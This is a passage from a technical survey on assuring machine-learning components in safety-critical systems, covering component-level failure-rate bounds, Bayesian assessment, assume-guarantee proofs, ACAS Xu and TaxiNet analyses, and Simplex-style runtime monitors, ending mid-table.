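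The calculation also requires that encounters occur in the same proportions as in use, that testers recognise every failure, and that no failures occur during the tests. Engineers at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain could meet these conditions. They ran 5,000 simulated emergencies through the reactor's protection software to support a failure probability of one in 1,000 at 99% confidence. Failures were easy to recognise because the right response was nearly always to shut the reactor down.

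If the proportions of encounter types differ between the tests and use, engineers can still make a weaker claim. In the simplest case, if no type of encounter is more than three times as common in use as in the tests, the failure probability in use is at most three times the failure probability under the test proportions. Bishop and Povyakalo examine the problem of differing proportions in detail in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*.

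Learned components usually fail to meet the requirement of no failures. A detector that misses 10% of objects in single images has almost no chance of passing 3,000 tests in a row. The team can define failure as something rarer, such as missing a pedestrian throughout the car's approach, or use a calculation that allows some failures.

### Collisions with obstacles on a straight road

*Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2021) gives a calculation of a system failure rate from component tests for automated braking. A car drives at constant speed along a straight, single-lane road that occasionally has stationary objects on it. Several times a second, the perception software estimates the distance to the nearest object. If an estimate falls below a threshold c, the car brakes as hard as the surface allows. The car needs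 a shorter distance b to stop, so the software produces k estimates in the buffer between c and b.

The car hits the object only if all k estimates are too long to trigger the brakes. Call each such estimate a miss. Misses tend to come in runs, but k misses together cannot be more common than the rarest of them alone:

P(collision with an object) ≤ P(all k estimates miss) ≤ min P(estimate j misses)

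Multiplying by the number of objects gives a limit for the whole car:

expected collisions per km ≤ P(miss) × objects per km

The first factor comes from perception tests, and the second from counting objects on roads, which doesn't require a driverless car. The limit holds even if the errors are fully dependent.

For a target of one collision per million kilometres, it is enough to show that both factors are below 0.001. Vaicenavicius and colleagues want 90% confidence overall, so they allow an 8% chance of error for the perception result and 2% for the road count. They assume both true values are 0.0005 and choose sample sizes that give each test an 80% chance of success. This takes 15,922 perception samples and 26,498 km of road counts.

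A test that allows no misses could support the claim with far fewer samples, about 2,500, but a detector with a true miss rate of 0.0005 would have only about a 28% chance of passing it. The larger sample supports the claim even with up to ten misses.

Testing the whole car to the same standard would take at least ln(10) × 1,000,000 ≈ 2.3 million km without a collision. The comparison is reasonably fair because the two approaches have similar chances of success. The component tests would both succeed about 64% of the time if they are independent, and a car with the assumed true rates would complete the 2.3 million km without a collision at least 56% of the time. If the true rates were close to 0.001 instead of 0.0005, the component tests would need far larger samples.

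Testers also need to choose their perception samples carefully. They may not know which of the k estimates is the most reliable, but they can pick one at random on each approach. This measures the average miss probability, and the lowest miss probability is never above the average. They should not use the car's sensors to decide which images to keep. If they saved only images in which the software reported a nearby object, they would throw away the misses.

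The calculation requires less testing partly because it assumes that the brakes always work and that the road always has the stated grip. If the brakes failed to stop the car in time at one object in 1,000, the limit on collisions would double. The calculation also treats needless braking as harmless, although it can cause harm on a real road. Vaicenavicius and colleagues present the example as a teaching model and do not claim that it is realistic.

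The method is still attractive for software that changes often. After retraining the network, the team has to repeat the perception tests but can keep the road counts. After moving to a new region, the team has to count the objects again and can keep the perception results only if the objects, light and weather are similar enough.

### Showing that the car is unsafe

Failing to prove safety does not prove danger, since the worst-case assumption about dependence may be too harsh. Vaicenavicius and colleagues therefore derive a limit in the other direction. They now make favourable assumptions: one extra estimate before the car must brake, and errors that are independent of each other. The result is

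P(collision with an object) ≥ (min P(estimate j misses))^(k+1)

Suppose k is 2, every estimate misses with probability 0.2, and there is one object every 1,000 km. The lower limit is then 0.2³ = 0.008 collisions per object, or 8 per million km. The car fails the target of one per million km even on these favourable assumptions, so a better analysis would not show that it meets the target. In practice, the team would use lower confidence limits for the miss probability and the number of objects.

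With a miss probability of 0.01, the same method cannot show whether the car meets the target, because the target lies between the lower limit of 0.001 collisions per million km and the upper limit of 10. To find out, the team would have to measure how often the car misses the same object in every image.

Independence is not quite the most favourable case. In theory, if a miss in one image made a correct estimate in the next more likely, collisions would be rarer than the formula allows. This is a small weakness, because a miss in one image usually makes a miss in the next more likely.

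### Twelve images of a runway sign

Pai works in the other direction, deriving a target for a neural network from a safety target for an aircraft. The system warns pilots when they taxi towards a No Entry sign. Pai starts from an allowance of 0.0004 per flight for missed signs and assumes two such signs per flight. This gives a target of 0.0002, meaning that the detector may fail to confirm a sign that is present in at most one taxi operation in 5,000.

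The detector examines 12 images during an approach and confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six. It therefore fails if there are seven or more misses. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability 0.1, independently of the other images, the failure probability is

P(M ≥ 7) = Σ C(12, i) × 0.1^i × 0.9^(12−i), summed from i = 7 to 12, ≈ 0.00005

where M is the number of misses and C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i images they fall in. That is a quarter of the permitted rate. The network could miss up to about 12.4% of images and still meet the target, so a requirement of 10% leaves some margin.

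Pai then calculates how many test images would estimate the miss rate closely enough. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on how far an average can stray from its true value, gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) = ln(2/0.001) / (2 × 0.012²) ≈ 26,393

With that many independent samples, the measured rate will be within ε = 0.012 of the true rate with probability at least 99.9%. This tolerance is half the gap between 10% and 12.4%. The inequality requires very few assumptions about the data, and Pai notes that other methods could need fewer samples.

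The weak point is the independence of the 12 images. Pai gives a taxiing speed of 30 knots, a pilot reaction time of three seconds and a detection distance of 85 metres. On those figures, the detector has little more than a second to confirm the sign before it is too late to stop. Dirt on the sign or a low sun will hardly change in that time. The same miss rate of 0.1 is compatible with very different results:

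| How misses occur | Probability that the detector fails | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|
| Independently in each image | about 0.00005 | a quarter |
| In all 12 images or in none | 0.1 | 500 times |
| Worst possible pattern | about 0.17 | about 860 times |

The last row follows from Markov's inequality, which limits how often a quantity that is never negative can be far above its average. The average number of misses is 12 × 0.1 = 1.2, so the probability of seven or more misses is at most 1.2/7 ≈ 0.17. A detector would reach this limit if it missed exactly seven images on 17% of approaches and none on the others.

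Even a little dependence between misses is enough to push the failure probability above the target. Suppose that low sun hides the sign in every image on one approach in 1,000, and that misses are otherwise independent at 10%. The overall miss rate rises only to 10.09%, but the failure probability rises to about 0.001, five times the target.

Pai accepts that the images are not independent but replies that the independence assumption is used to set the requirements, not to verify them. Testers must use realistic, dependent images to check the detector against all the requirements, including the requirement that it fail to confirm a sign at most once in 5,000 operations.

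This is a good answer if the team does that final check. The 10% requirement gives the network's designers a target, and a test on image sequences shows whether the complete detector works. But the 10% requirement alone is not enough. Pai argues that random misses lie between the best and worst possible behaviour, so requirements based on them are the minimum needed. A network that misses one sign in ten for the whole approach meets the same 10% limit but is far worse than one that misses at random.

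The most natural test therefore depends on where the component's boundary is drawn. If the component is the network alone, testers can score it on single images, and someone else has to infer from those scores how reliable the alert is. If the component also includes the step that counts detections, as in Pai, it outputs one answer per approach. Testing that output directly would take about 3/0.0002 = 15,000 failure-free approaches for 95% confidence. Testers would have to record 180,000 images instead of 26,393, but they would not have to assume anything about how misses within an approach relate to each other. The separate approaches would still have to be independent, so testers could not simply record the same few signs 15,000 times.

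### Weighting scores by operating conditions

All these calculations need failure rates that apply to the conditions of use. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, estimate such a rate for image classifiers and similar components. They divide the possible inputs into small cells, estimate how often each cell occurs in use, and measure how often the network errs within it. The overall error rate is again a weighted sum:

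λ = Σ Oᵢ × λᵢ

where Oᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the error rate there.

In a demonstration with two-number inputs, Dong and colleagues used 62,500 cells. They measured the error rate in a cell by drawing random inputs from it and counting wrong answers. A network that handles small variations of an image correctly gets a lower error rate this way, but an ordinary test set measures little of that ability. Photographs would require an enormous number of cells, so they compress the images into a few features and evaluate only a sample of cells.

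The method rests on seven stated assumptions, two of which matter a great deal. One is that the data represent actual use, although developers often collect training data with equal numbers of common and rare objects. The other is that the network's most frequent answer is correct in cells that contain no data, which Dong and colleagues assume because nobody has labelled an input there. If the network consistently mistakes an unfamiliar type of wheelchair for a bicycle, the calculation would count this as correct. The method could therefore underestimate errors in the unfamiliar cases that testers most want to find.

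Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, use a much coarser division, into situations that an engineer can name, such as a rainy night. They applied it to YOLOv12, a recent object detector, and a public set of driving images. The table shows how well the detector found people:

| Situation | People in the images | Found | Estimated share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 24,650 | 16,101 | 0.653 |
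| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 0.650 |
| Rainy, night | 375 | 218 | 0.581 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 0.250 |

The estimates differ slightly from the raw shares because the method adds one imaginary success and one failure to each row, which matters only when a row has little data. A single score of 0.653 almost completely hides the detector's poor result in fog. The fog sample has only 22 people, but a detector that found 65% of people would find five or fewer of them less than once in 10,000 such samples. That calculation treats the 22 people as independent, and they may come from only a few images, so the fog result is better treated as a strong reason for more tests than as a measurement.

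Weighting the situations by their frequency in the same images necessarily gives the same overall score, 0.653. However, the uncertainty is about 21 times as large on the scale that Herd and colleagues use, because some situations have so few data. The weights are more useful when the system moves somewhere else, such as a foggier city, because engineers can replace the old frequencies with the new city's without repeating every test.

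An untested situation is also less damaging than an untested component. Suppose a component passes 3,000 tests in clear weather but has never been tested in fog, which makes up 0.1% of encounters. Even if the component always fails in fog, the upper limit on its failure probability rises only from about 0.001 to about 0.002. The team can then test in fog, accept the higher figure, or, if the system can recognise fog in time, keep it out of fog.

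Separating the conditions also helps with common causes. For two detectors with miss rates a(s) and b(s) in situation s, the joint miss rate is

P(both miss) = Σ O(s) × a(s) × b(s)

if their misses are independent within each situation. For the invented car with fog in one encounter in 1,000, the formula gives 0.999 × 0.0002 + 0.001 × 1 × 1 ≈ 0.0012, the correct figure, which multiplying the overall miss rates did not. Vaicenavicius and colleagues make a similar suggestion: once engineers account for the weather and the layout of the scene, the remaining errors of a camera and a lidar should be only weakly related.

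That is plausible for sensor noise, but less so for two networks trained on similar examples. Both might miss a person in an unusual costume in perfect weather, and sorting the tests by weather would not reveal this shared failure. Testing both detectors on the same encounters still gives better evidence. Herd and colleagues evaluate only single components and leave combining several to future work.

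### Adding a few trials of the whole system

A team that has tested its components can usually run the whole system for a while too, though not long enough for that test to prove much by itself. Bayesian inference can combine the two kinds of evidence. The assessor starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates it after each trial. But a complete prior covers every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify that much detail. When failures are rare, the result can depend on the details the assessor had to invent.

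Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial prior from the assessor. In the version presented in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), the assessor states only the lowest failure rate that is physically possible and a probability θ that the system's failure rate is no higher than some ambitious goal ε. Many priors fit these constraints, so the method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the system after the trials and reports that confidence.

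For n trials without a failure, the confidence that the failure rate is no higher than a required limit p, where p is above ε, is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [ θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ ]

The least favourable prior puts all its probability on two failure rates. It gives probability θ to ε, the worst rate that meets the goal, and the rest to a rate just above p, where an unacceptable system is hardest to tell from a good one.

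Suppose the limit p is 0.001 and the goal ε is 0.0001. The number of failure-free trials needed for 95% confidence depends strongly on θ:

| Prior confidence θ that the goal is met | Failure-free trials of the whole system |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 3,270 |
| 0.8 | about 1,730 |
| 0.9 | about 830 |
| 0.95 | none |

The classical method requires 3,000 whole-system trials. Good component evidence can cut that number by more than two thirds, but weak evidence does not reduce it. For American road deaths, an assessor who was 90% sure that a car was 100 times safer than human drivers would need about 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million. Few assessors could defend such a strong belief before any road tests. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also finds that high prior confidence could make the mileage feasible, and illustrates this with curves of required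 miles.

Justifying θ is the hard part. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on the verification of safety subsystems, on simulation, and on how similar systems with similar evidence later performed. A team cannot use the 95% from a component test as θ, because that figure means a bad component would have failed the test 95% of the time, not that the component is 95% likely to be good. θ must also account for possible mistakes in the argument that connects the components to the whole system. If engineers are only 80% sure that their fault tree includes every important route to the hazard, they would struggle to defend a θ above 0.8, however good the component scores are.

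One failure during the trials can greatly increase the number of trials needed. In the example above, with θ = 0.9 and a lowest possible failure rate of one in a million, it raises the number from about 830 to about 7,700. Under the least favourable prior, a good system would now be almost perfect, so the failure is strong evidence of a bad one. An assessor who could justify a narrower range for good systems would need fewer trials.

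The trials may not be independent, for example if a car keeps driving the same quiet streets. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) derives limits for an assessor who doubts their independence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) applies the approach to driverless vehicles and finds that a very long run without failures can eventually reduce confidence. Such a run could mean that the car is reliable, or that the trials are so alike that one success nearly guarantees the next. In some cases a few scattered failures allow confidence to keep growing, because they show that the trials differ.

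Zhao and colleagues extend the method to software updates. The assessor states partial beliefs about how the failure rates before and after the update are related, which lets a team reuse some of its evidence from before the update.

Records of the trials also need enough detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a runtime monitor that either allows the car's planned movement or intervenes. In their example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two needless interventions and two missed ones. If the log records only that there were four failures, the number of missed interventions could be anywhere from zero to four. Salako and Muhammad show that such data can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when the assessor tries to be cautious.

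If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, even a detailed log may not show whether the car avoided a crash or braked for no reason. Testers then have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, usually in simulation, and errors in that reconstruction carry over into the monitor's estimated failure rate.

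## Mathematical proofs that combine component guarantees

Statistical calculations put an upper bound on how often a system fails, while a proof is meant to show something stronger, that the system cannot reach a dangerous state while stated conditions hold. To build such a proof from component guarantees, engineers need a valid rule for combining the guarantees and good reason to believe that each component meets its guarantee. With learned components, it is usually harder to get good reason to believe this than to find a valid rule.

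### Weyuker's axioms

Weyuker (1986), in *Axiomatizing Software Test Data Adequacy*, proposed eight axioms that any reasonable standard of "enough testing" should satisfy. Two of them concern parts and wholes:

- *Anticomposition.* There are programs P and Q such that a set of tests is adequate for P, and the outputs of P on those tests are adequate tests for Q, but the original tests are not adequate for P followed by Q.
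- *Antidecomposition.* There is a program with a component Q such that tests adequate for the program do not test Q adequately.

Weyuker supports the first axiom by arguing that joining two programs adds interactions. Without this axiom, testers could stop once the lowest-level modules had passed, and never test them together. For the second axiom, Weyuker imagines a program with a sorting routine that only ever receives data already in order. The program could pass every reasonable test without revealing whether the routine can sort, which would matter as soon as someone reused the routine elsewhere.

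Some popular testing standards violate anticomposition. Statement coverage, for example, requires only that the tests run every line of code. If the tests run every line of P, and P's outputs run every line of Q, then the same tests meet the standard for the combined program. But if P and Q each have two branches, two tests can run all four branches while covering only two of the four paths through the combined program. Scoring a detector and a planner separately can likewise miss combinations of their behaviors.

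The axioms require only that such programs exist. Rosenblum (1997), in *Adequate Testing of Component-Based Software*, objects that they therefore describe the worst case, not the usual one. Rosenblum proposes judging a component's tests against the inputs that the larger program actually sends it. A test set can then be adequate for the component in general but not for its use in one system, or the reverse. For example, a supplier might test a detector on thousands of images of pedestrians at dusk, all taken from the roof of a bus, but a maker of low sports cars would need images taken from closer to the ground.

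Testing the components can sometimes replace testing the whole system. In *Compositional Testing for FSM-Based Models*, Kanso and Chebaro (2014) treat each component as a finite state machine, which moves between a fixed number of states as inputs arrive. A component conforms to its specification if it produces only permitted outputs after any behaviour the specification allows. Under certain conditions, if every component conforms and engineers connect them correctly, the whole system conforms to the combined specification. Kanso and Chebaro still want tests to reflect how the system uses each component, and they blame the 1996 loss of the Ariane 5 rocket on software tested only for Ariane 4.

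This result has limited use for learned components, which lack a full specification. It also ensures safety only if the combined specification is safe. The Mars Polar Lander's software, for example, met its requirements but still destroyed the spacecraft.

### The assume-guarantee rule

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, give the simplest rule for combining contracts:

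if ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩ and ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩, then ⟨true⟩ M₁ ‖ M₂ ⟨P⟩

Here M₁ and M₂ are components, ‖ means they run together, P is the safety property and A is an assumption. The word "true" marks a claim that needs no assumption. In words, if M₁ keeps the system safe whenever A holds, and M₂ always makes A hold, then the two together keep the system safe.

Automatic braking makes a good example. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, use a lidar detector that finds obstacles by geometry, without any training. It is certain to detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height y satisfies

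y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Suppose that k is 0.02 and b is 0.2 metres. The detector, M₂, then guarantees A: it reports every stationary obstacle at least 1 metre tall by the time the car is 40 metres away.

The braking system, M₁, reacts in half a second and slows the car at 7 m/s². From speed v, the car stops within 40 metres if

0.5v + v²/(2 × 7) ≤ 40, which gives v ≤ 20.4 m/s, or about 73 km/h

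Below that speed, the car cannot hit a stationary obstacle a metre tall. Engineers could study the brakes without running the detector, and the detector without using a car.

If an assumption fails, so does the conclusion. The detector is certain to detect a crouching child 0.6 metres tall only at 20 metres, which lowers the safe speed to about 49 km/h. On a wet road where the brakes provide only 4 m/s², a car travelling at 73 km/h needs 62 metres to stop and hits the obstacle at about 48 km/h. The detector meets its guarantee in both cases, but the proof doesn't cover short obstacles or wet roads, and it doesn't show how bad the result will be.

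The word "true" in the rule is therefore optimistic for any physical component. The detector needs a clean, working lidar, and the brakes need grip. For each condition like these, engineers have to either find another component that guarantees it or write it into the operational design domain and check that the car stays inside that domain.

Feedback between components can make their guarantees depend on each other. Hard braking tips a car's nose down, which could tilt the lidar and shorten its range. The detector's guarantee would then depend on gentle braking, which itself depends on early detection. The simple rule does not apply because neither guarantee is unconditional. Engineers can sometimes repair the argument by proving that both guarantees hold at the start, and that each component meets its guarantee at the next moment if the other has met its own so far.

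Learned components also sometimes break their contracts. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) point out that proofs from contracts cannot measure how safe the system is when that happens. Contracts are still worth writing. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend that a learned component's contract cover sensor quality, delays and conditions of use, and that the component report "unknown" when these requirements are not met. They stress that the contract alone is not a guarantee.

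### Collisions in the ACAS Xu prototype

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers computed the best advice for each situation and stored it in a large table. Researchers then trained neural networks to reproduce an early version of the table in about a thousandth of the space. Once a second, the neural-network prototype takes the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angles between the two and both speeds. It advises its own aircraft to carry on, or to turn left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. It has 45 networks, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in height.

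Each network has six layers of 50 neurons, small enough for detailed analysis, and the set became a standard test for researchers who prove properties of neural networks. Most of their proofs concern a single run of a network, for example that it advises a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) explain that such a proof does not show that the aircraft will escape, because the turn may be too slow or the system may change its advice a second later.

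Bak and Tran therefore analysed the networks together with the motion of both aircraft. They assumed perfect sensors, instant and exact turns, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They counted a collision when the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation, which aviation calls a near mid-air collision. Their method works backwards:

1. Divide all possible collisions into groups by position, direction, speeds, previous advice and whether the relative height is changing. The first attempt had 1,267,200 groups.
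2. For each group, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Round those earlier states to a grid and run the networks on them. Keep the states in which the networks give the advice that leads to the collision.
4. Repeat until no earlier states remain, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, which is beyond the system's range. In the second case, two aircraft that began far apart can collide while following the system's advice.

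Rounding leaves a finite number of inputs, so the researchers can run the networks on all of them instead of reasoning about individual neurons. A proof of safety then applies only to a system that rounds its inputs in flight.

The search found collisions within about a minute of computing time. Bak and Tran replayed them on the original networks without rounding, and the aircraft still collided. In one case, a slow aircraft began turning as soon as a fast intruder came into range, but could not get clear. In another, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into danger.

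In a third collision, the system switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before impact. At that moment, the angle to the intruder passed from −π to π, which are the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's input scale. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause. If they are right, the weakness was in how the system encoded the angle for the network, and a proof about one run of the network would be unlikely to reveal it.

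The researchers then restricted the conditions until they could prove the rounded version safe. The proof used a finer grid, covered speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second for the system's own aircraft, and checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. When that aircraft flew at 950 to 1,000 feet per second, they again found a collision using the original networks.

The proved range is of little practical use because 1,000 feet per second is about 680 mph, faster than airliners normally cruise, and the system was meant to work from 100 feet per second upwards. Bak and Tran also proved the rounded version safe for one slow pair of speeds, 200 feet per second for the aircraft and 185 for the intruder. Their analysis checks the distance only once a second, and two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second can cross the whole 1,000-foot danger zone in half a second, between checks. Bak and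 Tran describe a way to extend the method to cover the time between checks.

They also compared the method with random simulation under the same favourable assumptions. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulations for level flight, and another 100 batches of the same size for aircraft whose relative height was changing.

| | Level flight | Changing relative height |
|---|---|---|
| Average collisions per 1.5 million simulations | 17.07 | 0.07 |
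| Fastest own aircraft in any simulated collision | 452 ft/s | 343 ft/s |
| Fastest own aircraft in a collision found by working backwards | 882 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

Simulation was enough to show that the prototype was unsafe in level flight. When height could change, however, a team running 1.5 million simulations would have had about a 93% chance of finding no failures. Simulation also missed the collisions at higher speeds, and no number of collision-free runs could have proved that a range of speeds was safe.

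These collisions do not show that the prototype was worse than no system. Bak and Tran drew their starting conditions evenly from the whole operating range, so the counts do not predict how often collisions would occur in real traffic. Developers usually judge such a system by comparing near collisions with and without it in many simulated encounters. A system can do well overall by that measure and still cause some collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

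The earlier proofs about single networks were correct, but they covered too small a component to support a claim about collisions, because the risk also depended on the aircraft's motion, the switching between networks and the encoding of angles.

### TaxiNet: a summary of the camera's errors

The ACAS Xu networks take only a few numbers as input, so an analyst can divide the input space into a grid. A camera image has far too many possible values for this, and nobody can write an equation for how a taxiway will look in every light.

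This problem arises in TaxiNet, Boeing's experimental system for steering aircraft along taxiways. Its neural network uses a camera image to estimate how far the aircraft is from the taxiway's centre line and which way it is pointing. A controller then steers the aircraft back towards the line. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and point no more than 35 degrees away from the line's direction.

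Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, replaced the camera and the network with a table of error probabilities. They ran the network on 11,108 images with known positions and counted its answers. These are the results for heading:

| True heading | Network answers "straight" | Network answers "left" | Network answers "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
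| Straight | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| Left | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 |
| Right | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

A similar table covers the distance from the line. Păsăreanu and colleagues combined both tables with a simple model of the controller and the aircraft to produce a Markov chain, which is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another. Standard software can then calculate the chance of ever reaching a forbidden state. The calculation uses only the network's error rates, so the network's size makes no difference.

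Two steps of the chain show how an error becomes a hazard. Let the aircraft start on the line, pointing straight ahead. With probability 0.266, mistaken estimates make the controller turn right, which leaves the aircraft to the right of the line and pointing right. From there, with probability 0.037, the next estimates cause another right turn, which takes the heading past the limit. The chance of both is

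0.266 × 0.037 ≈ 0.010

The model is too coarse for this 1% to describe a real aircraft, since each turn command moves the aircraft a whole category. The model is more useful for comparing designs. Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a run-time guard, a set of rules that uses values inside the network to reject images on which the network is likely to be wrong. About 82% of images pass. With the guard, the same two-step calculation gives 0.237 × 0.018 ≈ 0.004, or 0.4%. The guard raises the network's heading accuracy only from 70% to 76%, but it cuts this risk by more than half.

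The guard takes a new image after each rejection, and the system aborts after ten rejections in a row. Like the runway-sign calculation, the model treats successive images as independent, so it probably understates how often rejections and wrong estimates come in long runs.

The zero in the table means that the network classified none of 2,101 images of an aircraft pointing left as "right", but by the 3/p rule, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.14%. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the whole system to allow for limited data, but left out the transitions that they had never observed. Their software could not calculate these intervals beyond four steps within two hours, although it calculated single estimates for 30 steps in under a tenth of a second.

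All these figures assume that the test images represent the conditions of use. Watson and colleagues found that TaxiNet's heading estimates were 91.25% accurate on a set of bright images but only 53.87% accurate on a dark set. They therefore build a separate table for each condition and join the results in order. Suppose the aircraft taxis from sunlight into shade. The probability of failure is

P(failure) = x·b₁ + x·A₁·b₂

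Here x lists the probability of each starting position, and b₁ lists the chance of failing in the sunlight from each one. A₁ contains the chances of getting through the sunlight and ending in each position, and b₂ lists the chance of failing in the shade from each of those positions. An aircraft that leaves the sunlight well off the line is more likely to fail in the shade, so multiplying two average success rates would generally give the wrong answer. Watson and colleagues also derive limits that hold for any order of conditions, which is useful because nobody knows in advance when a cloud will pass.

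### Deriving what the camera network must do

In *Assumption Generation*, Păsăreanu and colleagues calculate what the camera and the network must do to keep the aircraft safe by analysing only the rest of the system. They first check the controller and the aircraft with perfect estimates, which exposes faults that better perception could not fix. They then work backwards from the forbidden states and exclude every sequence of estimates that could lead to one. The remaining sequences form the weakest assumption, the least demanding requirement that keeps the aircraft safe. A perception component is safe with this controller if and only if it meets that requirement.

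Such a requirement can be quite different from "be accurate". In the simplified model from the closed-loop study, an aircraft can be on the centre line but pointing right. If the network estimates the position correctly but the heading as "left", the controller turns the aircraft further right, and it exceeds the heading limit. If the network instead estimates the heading as "straight", which is also wrong, the aircraft drifts, but a later estimate can correct this. The heading table contains 211 errors of the first kind and 744 of the second. A test that measured only accuracy would count both kinds equally, and a developer might spend months reducing the less urgent one.

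To complete the proof, Păsăreanu and colleagues would have to show that the real camera and network always meet the assumption. They consider this infeasible because the network is too complex and nobody can model the camera and its surroundings precisely. They have therefore proved only the first half of the assume-guarantee rule. They propose using the assumption as a requirement for training and testing the network, or to monitor its outputs during operation.

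The monitor has no access to the aircraft's true position (if the system had it, the network would be unnecessary). It therefore has to reject any sequence of estimates that could be dangerous from some possible position, so it will sometimes intervene when the aircraft is safe.

### Compositional falsification

When a full proof is out of reach, engineers can use the same division into parts to search for failures. Tommaso Dreossi and colleagues developed a method of this kind, compositional falsification, and demonstrated it on automatic emergency braking. It avoids running a slow image network in every simulation:

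1. Simulate a simple model of the car with a detector that is always right, and record the situations in which it crashes.
2. Repeat with a detector that is always wrong.
3. Keep the situations in which the car is safe with the perfect detector and crashes with the wrong one. These are the only situations in which the detector's answer decides the outcome.
4. Search for images from those situations that the real network gets wrong.
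5. Run the complete system on those images to see whether it actually crashes.

In the braking example, a car travelling at 20 m/s needs about 39 metres to stop. If an obstacle first comes into view at 30 metres, even perfect detection cannot prevent a crash, because the car is going too fast. A missed detection is harmless if the obstacle is beside the road. The image search can therefore concentrate on obstacles in the lane that come into view more than 39 metres away, especially on images in which the car still has time to stop.

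This is an efficient way to choose component tests, because the whole system determines which inputs matter. However, as Păsăreanu and colleagues note of falsification in general, it can find failures but cannot guarantee that none exist. The always-wrong detector also may not be the worst one. In Tempe, the danger came partly from labels that kept changing, and a detector that consistently made the same error might have degraded the predictions less.

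### Runtime monitors and Simplex designs

A third approach is to prove that the system stays safe whatever the learned component does. Lui Sha pioneered this approach for control systems with the Simplex architecture, which pairs a complex, high-performance controller with a simple backup that engineers can verify. A monitor switches to the backup before the system reaches a state in which the backup could no longer keep it safe. Zheng and colleagues recommend this kind of design for machines that contain large general-purpose models, because direct proofs about such models are very hard to scale.

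A perfect monitor removes the learned component from the critical set for the hazard that the monitor guards against. In a fault tree, that hazard occurs only if both the learned component errs and the monitor fails. The learned component's Birnbaum importance is therefore the probability that the monitor fails, which is zero if the proof holds in practice.

Bansal and colleagues list the conditions for such a proof:

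- *A sound check.* If the monitor accepts an action, the action really does meet the safety constraints.
- *A way out.* The system starts in a state from which the backup has a safe action, and that action always leads to another such state.
- *Valid conditions.* The system stays within the conditions for which engineers established the first two.

Their theorem is that the system then always chooses an action that meets the constraints. Long-term safety also requires the monitor to reject any action by the learned component that would leave the backup unable to meet the constraints later, a condition the theorem does not include. Suppose the car in the braking example is travelling at 20 m/s, and the learned planner proposes accelerating at 3 m/s² for half a second. The monitor must reject this action even though no obstacle is in sight, because at 21.5 m/s the car would need about 44 metres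 to stop, and the detector guarantees detection only within 40 metres.

*Perception Simplex*, an earlier design by several of the same researchers, applies this idea to missed obstacles. The geometric lidar detector runs beside the learned one, and the safety layer brakes to a full stop if the learned layer misses an obstacle that matters. The guarantee assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are stationary or moving away, so it does not cover a pedestrian who steps off the kerb. A team could use it to justify less testing of the learned detector on parked cars and fallen cargo, but not on people crossing the road.

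Full stops also make the car hard to use, because the safety layer has no lane information and may brake for a car parked beside the road. *Synergistic Simplex*, which Bansal and colleagues published in May 2026, makes two changes. When the monitor rejects an action, it first sends the reason to the learned planner, which produces a new plan, and the car brakes only if that plan is also unsafe. The safety layer can also use the learned lane detector, so that it brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for those in the next lane, and ignores those further away.

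Using learned lane information in a safety layer is controversial because safety standards normally keep unverified outputs out of that layer. Bansal and colleagues permit it only if the learned function is independent of the one being guarded, meaning that neither feeds into the other. They prohibit using anything upstream of the learned obstacle detector, since one fault there could cause errors in both detectors.

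Their calculation shows the downside of the change. Let f₁ be the chance that a lane-detection fault directly causes a failure, f₂ the chance that an unguarded obstacle-detection fault does so, and f₃ the chance that a lane-detection fault misleads the safety layer. The last column uses invented values of f₁ = 0.2 and f₂ = f₃ = 0.5.

| Design | Failure chance if only obstacle detection is faulty | Failure chance if both are faulty | Example with both faulty |
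|---|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | f₂ | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 0.6 |
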